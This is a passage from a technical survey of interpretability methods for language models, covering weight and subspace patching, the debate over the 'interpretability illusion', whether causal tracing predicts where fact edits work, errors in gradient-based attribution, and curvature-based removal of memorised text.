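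Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge versions of Llama-2-13B tuned for code, mathematics and instructions, giving each version more weight on the components where it scored higher. This method had the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations.

Weight patching needs a pair of models and can only find differences between them. If the base model already has the machinery for writing in capitals, it scores zero however much the behaviour depends on it. The method can also miss changes that only work together. Suppose tuning makes a neuron write a new signal and a head read it. Copying either one alone has no effect because the signal must be both written and read, so both score zero. The method most easily finds changes whose readers already exist in the base model, which may partly explain why shallow neurons rank so high.

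### How a patch can create a pathway

Researchers often patch one direction of a component's activation instead of the whole vector. With a unit direction v, donor activation a_A and receiver activation a_B, the patched activation is

a_B + (v^T a_A − v^T a_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace of activations can change a model's output as if the patch had switched a feature, even when the patched component normally plays no part in the behaviour.

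Suppose a layer has two neurons and its output matrix is W = (0, 1), so the output depends only on the second neuron. The first neuron is 1 on the donor and −1 on the receiver, and the second is always 0. The first neuron's direction is *disconnected* because it can't affect the output. The second neuron's direction is *dormant* because it could change the output but never varies.

| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Layer's output |
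| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The last patch takes the difference between the two inputs along the disconnected direction and writes half of it along the dormant direction, creating an activation that neither input produces.

Real MLPs have many dimensions where this can happen. Each MLP in GPT-2-small has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output.

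Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on the task in which GPT-2-small must identify which of two named people receives an object. Heads in the eighth and ninth layers write whether the correct name came first or second, and the name-mover heads read this later. The ninth layer's MLP sits between them, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. The researchers used *distributed alignment search*, which finds directions by gradient descent, to look for a direction whose patch makes the model act as if the names had swapped places. They did this once in the MLP's activations and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the gap between the two names' logits. At 100% the gap is closed, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

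| Patch | MLP activations | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of a direction is the part that the queries of three name-mover heads can't read. Removing this part barely changes the stream direction's effect, whereas the MLP direction loses most of its effect without its own disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so this kind of effect doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned.

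The same pattern appeared in factual recall. In GPT-2-XL, the researchers found single directions in MLP activations that, when patched, changed the completion of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The change disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

### Rank-one edits that do the same

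A weight edit can open the same kind of pathway. In the two-neuron example, changing W from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) makes the output depend on the first neuron, which previously had zero weight. The edit gives the receiver an output of 1, as the patch did. Unlike the patch, it also changes the donor's output, from 0 to −1.

ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes facts in language models by adding a rank-one matrix p q^T to an MLP's output matrix W. The vectors p and q are chosen so that the MLP produces a new answer for one subject and otherwise changes as little as possible.

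Makelov and colleagues compared this with an intervention that replaces the activation a entering W with a − (v^T a) v, where v can have any length. As with an ordinary projection, this is equivalent to changing W to W − W v v^T. To imitate a ROME edit, they chose v so that W v points along p. This doesn't constrain the disconnected part of v, which W maps to zero, so they chose that part to make v^T a follow q^T a as closely as possible. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2-XL, the imitation was very similar to the ROME edit on every measure they used, including the *rewrite score*, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase. Without the disconnected part of v, the rewrite score was always below 0.001.

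Conversely, for any one-direction patch of an MLP's activation between two prompts, there is a rank-one weight edit that changes the MLP's output by the same amount at the patched token. The edit also acts at all the other tokens, but in tests on factual prompts this barely changed the model's predictions.

A weight edit that successfully changes a model's answer about a fact does not prove that the edited weights stored that fact. The edit may have created a new route to the answer in a layer that the old route did not use.

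Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might instead contain two parts that both carry the feature and normally cancel. In the two-neuron example, W = (0, 1) is also the sum of (½, ½) and (−½, ½), which contribute −½ and ½ on the receiver. They consider such a pair less likely, because every MLP between two communicating components would need one, while most known circuits use only a few components.

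If a parameter decomposition learned those two pieces as subcomponents, deleting the first would raise the receiver's output from 0 to ½, which would look like evidence that the layer matters there. Training with separate masks discourages such cancelling pairs.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good description of a representation may well include such directions.

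Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. Makelov and colleagues treat (0, 0, 1) as the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory one, though patching either has the same effect. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the faithful direction, the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), kept only 20% of the effect, so the faithful direction is also an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' test.

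The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 40%, which is better. Wu and colleagues add that rescaling the remainder to unit length, as the original code does, would make the loss larger, but in this network rescaling lets both directions keep their full effect. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the faithful direction here. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction between faithful and illusory directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. In GPT-2-small, the test did separate the MLP from the residual stream.

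Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the percentage reduction in the logit gap. The MLP patch reduced the gap by 46.7% but flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also count as a reduction of about 50% in the gap. But the average gap in this task is about 3.5 logits, so the patch reduced it by roughly 1.6, a substantial effect for one direction in one layer.

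Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and evaluated on the same single pair of facts, so it may only produce the donor's answer and would probably fail on other facts. This undermines any claim to have found a general representation of facts. It also gives another reason why a patch can succeed without finding where a fact is stored, so it doesn't justify inferring a storage site from a successful patch.

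The two groups agree on most of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position experiment, patching the best direction flipped the answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's developers chose which layers to edit by *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the normal activations at a few layers and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

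Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at several different layers. If tracing locates the weights to edit, the rewrite score, which measures how well the edit worked, should be higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

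ROME's edit worked at almost every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Most of the variation probably comes from the edit doing badly at the last layer.

Replacing a fact might be a poor test, since the new answer only has to outweigh the old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and restoring the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy. They used four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variation. The clearest relationship appeared when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite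 a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing. There was no useful relationship even for erasing a fact, where its location should matter most. Locating facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them led to the same conclusion.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in another layer can override what the model has accumulated. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are one way this could happen. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where the network carries factual information, but they consider that a separate question from where to intervene.

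Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model's answers more truthful and worked much better than doing the same at random heads, which seemed to be good evidence that the selected heads were special. Wang and Veitch then trained the best rank-one update they could find for each set of heads. The selected heads now did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but random sets often did too. Of 24 randomly chosen single heads, five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.

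Each single-head edit writes through one head's output weights, but its strength depends on the outputs of all the heads in that layer, so the edit is not fully local. The experiment therefore shows that many heads can deliver the change, but it doesn't show that each head contains enough information to determine when the change should occur.

Later work on facts mostly supports Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a follow-up study reached the same conclusion on more models, and it proposes choosing layers by their gradients instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that rephrasing the prompt can change which layer tracing identifies. Three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), a method for editing knowledge, does this,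 although its own measurements show the peak moving from layer 8 to layer 14 in a Qwen3 model after instruction tuning.

Tracing sometimes predicts which layers are best to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already fallen. Ablating MLPs gave nearly the same locations as tracing in both models, so two localisation methods can agree and still be a poor guide to editing. These correlations compare average results across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact.

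*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a small benefit from tracing in Gemma3, a model that handles images as well as text. Editing the traced layers instead of the last three raised the success rate from 94.8% to 95.2%. On fine-grained measures, generalisation rose from 70.9 to 75.0, but preservation of other knowledge fell from 19.8 to 17.4. The last layers are also a weak baseline, since they were the worst place to edit in GPT-J.

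Localisation may be more useful when it separates the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that causal tracing and a gradient-based version of activation patching both select more of the weights that extract an answer than of those that look up the fact. It argues that this makes edits guided by these methods less robust, and that editing the lookup weights works better. An edit to the extraction weights can change the answer to the test prompt while leaving the fact available by other routes. The rewrite score can't detect this because it measures only the new answer's probability on that prompt.

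## Predicting ablations from gradients and curvature

Measuring every ablation exactly takes one run of the network for each component and input. The four-layer language model has 9,972 subcomponents, so each prompt would take that many runs, and testing combinations would take more. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from derivatives. A single *backward pass* computes how fast one output number changes with each weight and activation, and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs.

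### The derivative with respect to a mask

Let s be a score, such as the difference between two logits. At token position t, subcomponent c adds m_c h_c(t) U_c to its matrix's output. The activations entering the matrix don't depend on the mask, so h_c(t) stays fixed as m_c changes. At m_c = 1, the chain rule then gives

∂s/∂m_c = Σ_t h_c(t) ∂s/∂h_c(t)

Deleting the subcomponent lowers its mask by 1, so the estimated change in the score is

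−Σ_t h_c(t) ∂s/∂h_c(t)

*Attribution patching* estimates the effect of an activation patch in the same way, by multiplying the derivative by the new value minus the old one. If the new value is zero, this difference is −h_c(t), and summing over positions gives the formula above. The gradient estimate for deleting a subcomponent is therefore attribution patching with zero as the baseline.

In the two-component example, the output is (3, 1) and h_1 = 2. Suppose the score is the square of the first output coordinate, which is 9. Its derivative with respect to h_1 is 6, so the estimated drop from deleting subcomponent 1 is 6 × 2 = 12. The real drop is 8, from 9 to 1. Because the score is quadratic, the second-order term (½ × 2 × 2² = 4) equals the whole error.

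The sum over positions matches a permanent deletion, but it can hide effects at single tokens. If the terms at two tokens are 3 and −3, the mask derivative is zero even though ablating the subcomponent at either token alone would change the score.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

½ δ^T H δ + remainder

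where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. One might expect this curvature to come from the nonlinearity at the patched component itself. In three model families, however, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

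Two backward passes are enough to compute δ^T H δ without writing out H. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split δ into K equal steps and correct the estimate at each one, which divides their bound on the remaining error by K². Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. These corrections cover one component at a time. Patching components i and j together adds a term δ_i^T H_ij δ_j, the leading part of their interaction. The amount of computation needed to find this term for every pair grows with the square of the number of components.

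A remedy that takes less compute is to run a few exact patches and learn corrections from the errors they reveal. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's errors tended to recur across prompts of the same task. Corrections learned from a few measured prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. Both studies patched between contrasting prompts. Deleting a subcomponent may be a bigger change, so the errors could be larger.

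### Saturation

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability sigmoid(8m), where m is the mask on one subcomponent and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At m = 1 the probability is 0.9997, and the curve is almost flat. The table compares the actual drop in probability as m decreases with the drop estimated from derivatives at m = 1.

| Mask | Actual drop | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate from gradient and curvature |
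| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The gradient predicts a drop of 0.003 for full removal, but the true drop is 0.5. Adding the curvature hardly improves the estimate, because neither derivative at m = 1 contains much information about the steep part of the curve near zero. Both estimates are reasonable only for a small reduction in the mask.

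*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along the path to the replacement value. Here, the average of the gradients at masks of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.4996, almost exactly the true drop. But each gradient needs its own run, so the method saves much less compute.

### Gradients in attribution-based decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition relied on the same kind of estimate. Braun and colleagues scored the importance of each component P_c on an input x as

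A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o (Σ_i ∂f_o/∂θ_i P_c,i)² )

where o runs over the d outputs and i over all the weights. The inner sum is the first-order estimate of how much output o changes when the component is removed, and the rest of the formula takes the root mean square over outputs. For a single subcomponent, the inner sum is the mask derivative above.

At each training step, the researchers ran the original network, computed these attributions and kept only the components with the highest values, up to a fixed number per batch. They then ran a second network whose weights were the sum of the kept components, and trained those components to reproduce the original output. Another loss term penalised components of high rank. In some experiments, they also trained the second network to match the original's hidden activations, so that the components couldn't reach the right output by a different computation.

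Braun and colleagues used attributions instead of removing the inactive components in every combination, which would have taken too many runs. In one toy network, they tested random combinations and found that removing them made little difference to the output. They also warned that a saturated softmax in an attention head would make gradients misleading, so a component that the network needs could receive a low attribution and be left out of the second run.

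In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues gave three reasons for replacing the method:

- Components as large as the whole network used too much memory.
- The results depended heavily on how many components the experimenter chose to keep.
- Gradient attributions are often poor approximations of the effects of real ablations.

The new method worked better, but it changed all three things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dropping gradients.

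### Decomposing the gradients themselves

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients. For each input, they measure the divergence between the model's output and its output on another, randomly drawn input, and compute the gradient of this divergence with respect to the weights. The two outputs must differ because the divergence of an output from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient would also be zero.

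The method learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space such that a few of them can approximately rebuild the gradient for any pair of inputs. If ∇D is that gradient, training minimises

‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖

V_in converts the gradient into one coefficient per direction, Λ keeps the largest 10% of coefficients in a batch, and V_out converts those back into a change in the weights. Unlike parameter components, these directions don't have to sum to the network's weights. Each has unit length and an arbitrary sign, so there is no natural way to delete one. Chrisman and colleagues instead run the network with weights W + δv, where W is the original weights, v is a direction, and δ is a scalar.

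On the toy network with five features in two dimensions, the method found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. In a network that computed linear combinations of 10 inputs, each direction corresponded to a single input, and the coefficients derived from the directions correlated with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

To check the directions, the researchers moved the weights along each one and measured the outputs on 1,000 inputs. In the five-feature network, each move mainly changed the matching feature's output, and a large enough move switched that feature off. A deeper network that squared each of its five inputs was a harder test, because its output depends on its weights in a more complicated way. Each move again mainly changed the matching output. Large moves began to change the other outputs too, but far less.

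Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 directions, with a reconstruction error of 40%. Many directions had a recognisable role. One mattered most after "Thank", where the next word is "you", and another after "Once upon". The evidence for these roles comes from derivatives at the original weights. The researchers moved the weights only in the toy networks, so we don't know whether a large move along the "Thank" direction would affect the model's predictions on other text. They accept that local gradients may fail for some directions, and suspect that gradients work as well as they do because large networks have more parameters than necessary.

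### Curvature and the cost of removal

The gradient of the divergence is zero at the original weights, so the curvature is the leading term in predicting how far an ablation moves a model from its original output.

Let d be the change in the log probability of some output after an edit. The new probabilities still sum to 1, so the average of e^d under the original probabilities is 1. For small d, e^d is about 1 + d + d²/2, which means that the average of −d is about half the average of d². The average of −d is exactly the KL divergence between the two models. If the edit removes a component θ_c, then d is about −g^T θ_c, where g is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the weights. The divergence is therefore approximately

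½ θ_c^T F θ_c

where F, the *Fisher information matrix*, is the average of g g^T over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. In words, F records how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight and to each pair of weights together. Lowering the mask only to m multiplies the estimate by (1 − m)², so removing half of a component should cost a quarter as much as removing all of it. Removing two components together adds θ_c^T F θ_d, so their costs add up only if this term is zero.

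The formula is accurate when the change is modest. If the right answer has probability sigmoid(0.8m), the estimated divergence from full removal is 0.068 and the true divergence is 0.074. If the probability is sigmoid(8m), the estimate is 0.011 and the true divergence is 0.69.

F has a row and a column for every weight, which is far too many to store for a language model. A common approximation called K-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and builds its part of F from two smaller matrices: A, the average of a a^T for the activations entering the matrix, and G, the same average for the gradients at its output. For a subcomponent, the estimated cost of removal becomes

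½ (V_c^T A V_c)(U_c^T G U_c)

The first bracket is the average of h_c², and the second is the average squared derivative of the log probability with respect to h_c. K-FAC thus multiplies two averages, whereas the exact calculation would average the product. If a subcomponent is active only on inputs where it has little effect on later layers, removing it barely changes the model's output, but K-FAC can still predict a substantial change.

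### Removing flat directions from a language model

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses K-FAC to choose which weights to remove. Although earlier work had linked memorised examples to sharp curvature, the directions they depend on may be flat on average, because each memorised passage may have its own direction that is flat for all other text. Suppose 10,000 passages each have a direction with curvature 1 on that passage and 0 on the others. Each direction's average curvature is then 0.0001. A direction that every input uses, with curvature 0.01, has an average a hundred times higher. Removing the directions that are flattest on average should therefore remove memorised text first.

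The researchers wrote each matrix in terms of the eigenvectors u_i of G and v_j of A:

W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_j^T

Each term is a rank-one matrix whose curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, λ_i μ_j. In OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25. They kept the highest-curvature terms that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

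The edit ranks terms by their curvature, λ_i μ_j, but the second-order estimate of the damage from deleting a term is ½ C_ij² λ_i μ_j, which also depends on the coefficient C_ij. A term with curvature 0.01 and coefficient 10 has a predicted damage of 0.5, whereas one with curvature 1 and coefficient 0.1 has a predicted damage of 0.005. The edit would delete the first term before the second, even though its predicted damage is larger.

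Merullo and colleagues tested memorisation by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it reproduced the next 48 tokens of training text, or the next 8 tokens of a famous quotation, word for word. They compared the edit with deleting the smallest terms in the singular value decomposition (SVD), which ignores curvature, and with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask over individual weights to make the model forget given passages. Lower perplexity means less error on ordinary text.

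| Edit | Training text recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Flat directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small SVD terms removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit needed a list of passages to forget only to choose the layers, and it generalised to quotations much better than BalancedSubnet. But the SVD edit did about as well in this model, so these results are weak evidence that curvature identifies anything special. The evidence is stronger in a 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived the SVD edit, at similar perplexity. In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, both edits reduced the memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit recovered the true label more often (66.5% against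 58.9%).

The edit also damaged some abilities much more than others. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. When the trivia questions came with a source text, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. Accuracy on evaluating logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

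These losses matter for methods that treat flat directions as safe to edit. *CrispEdit* (2026), for example, projects updates onto low-curvature directions to preserve a model's other abilities. A small change along a flat direction can be harmless even if deleting everything the model stores there does damage. A rare fact also contributes little to an average over ordinary text.

Merullo and colleagues also measured activations at the input to one MLP. The flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Tasks that activated the flat directions more also tended to lose more accuracy after the edit. This evidence is correlational, since they measured activations in the unedited model, and it covers only the read directions v_j. It shows that memorised text activates the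 flat directions more strongly, but not that recitation depends on those activations at the tokens where it happens.

### The choice of layer and data

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the same idea on networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise, whose random labels it could only memorise. In the first layer, keeping about 45 of the most curved directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary pictures but less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, no cutoff separated accuracy on the pictures from accuracy on the noise.

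The data used to compute F also mattered. In a network trained with 10% wrong labels, curvature computed on correctly labelled images separated the real task from the memorised labels. The separation disappeared when the researchers included the wrong labels and ranked directions across the whole network. A group defined by curvature therefore depends on the dataset, much as mean ablation does.

Directions that look specific to one memorised example may also matter for others. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine most curved directions for a single noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. When they did the same for an ordinary picture, accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed. They also point out that the Fisher matrix describes small changes to the weights, whereas deleting directions can change them a great deal.

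### Testing a group defined by curvature

The most direct test is to remove the group in stages and compare the measured divergence with ½(1 − m)² θ_c^T F θ_c. If full removal produces about four times as much divergence as half removal, the result is consistent with the quadratic estimate. In the sigmoid(8m) example the ratio is 42, so the test would show that the estimate fails. A group can still matter when the estimate fails, but then the ablation is the only evidence that it does, and the curvature only helped choose what to ablate.

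The effect should also be larger than the effect of ablating the same number of random directions in the same matrices, with the same amount of weight removed. This control is particularly important for verbatim recitation, which is easy to break. If an edit made each token wrong with an independent probability of 5%, only 9% of 48-token passages would survive intact. A second set of random directions, scaled to raise perplexity by the same amount as the chosen group, would show whether ablating that group harms memorised text more than general damage does. The SVD edit partly serves this purpose, but it isn't random, since directions with small singular values may tend to be flat.

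Zeroing the same rank-one contributions to the activations at every token would only reproduce the weight edit. A more informative test would zero them only while the model recites a memorised passage and, in a separate run, only on the text before the passage. If the first run stops the recitation and the second doesn't, the group contributes during recall itself. Repeating the first run on ordinary passages of the same length would show whether the damage is specific to memorised text.
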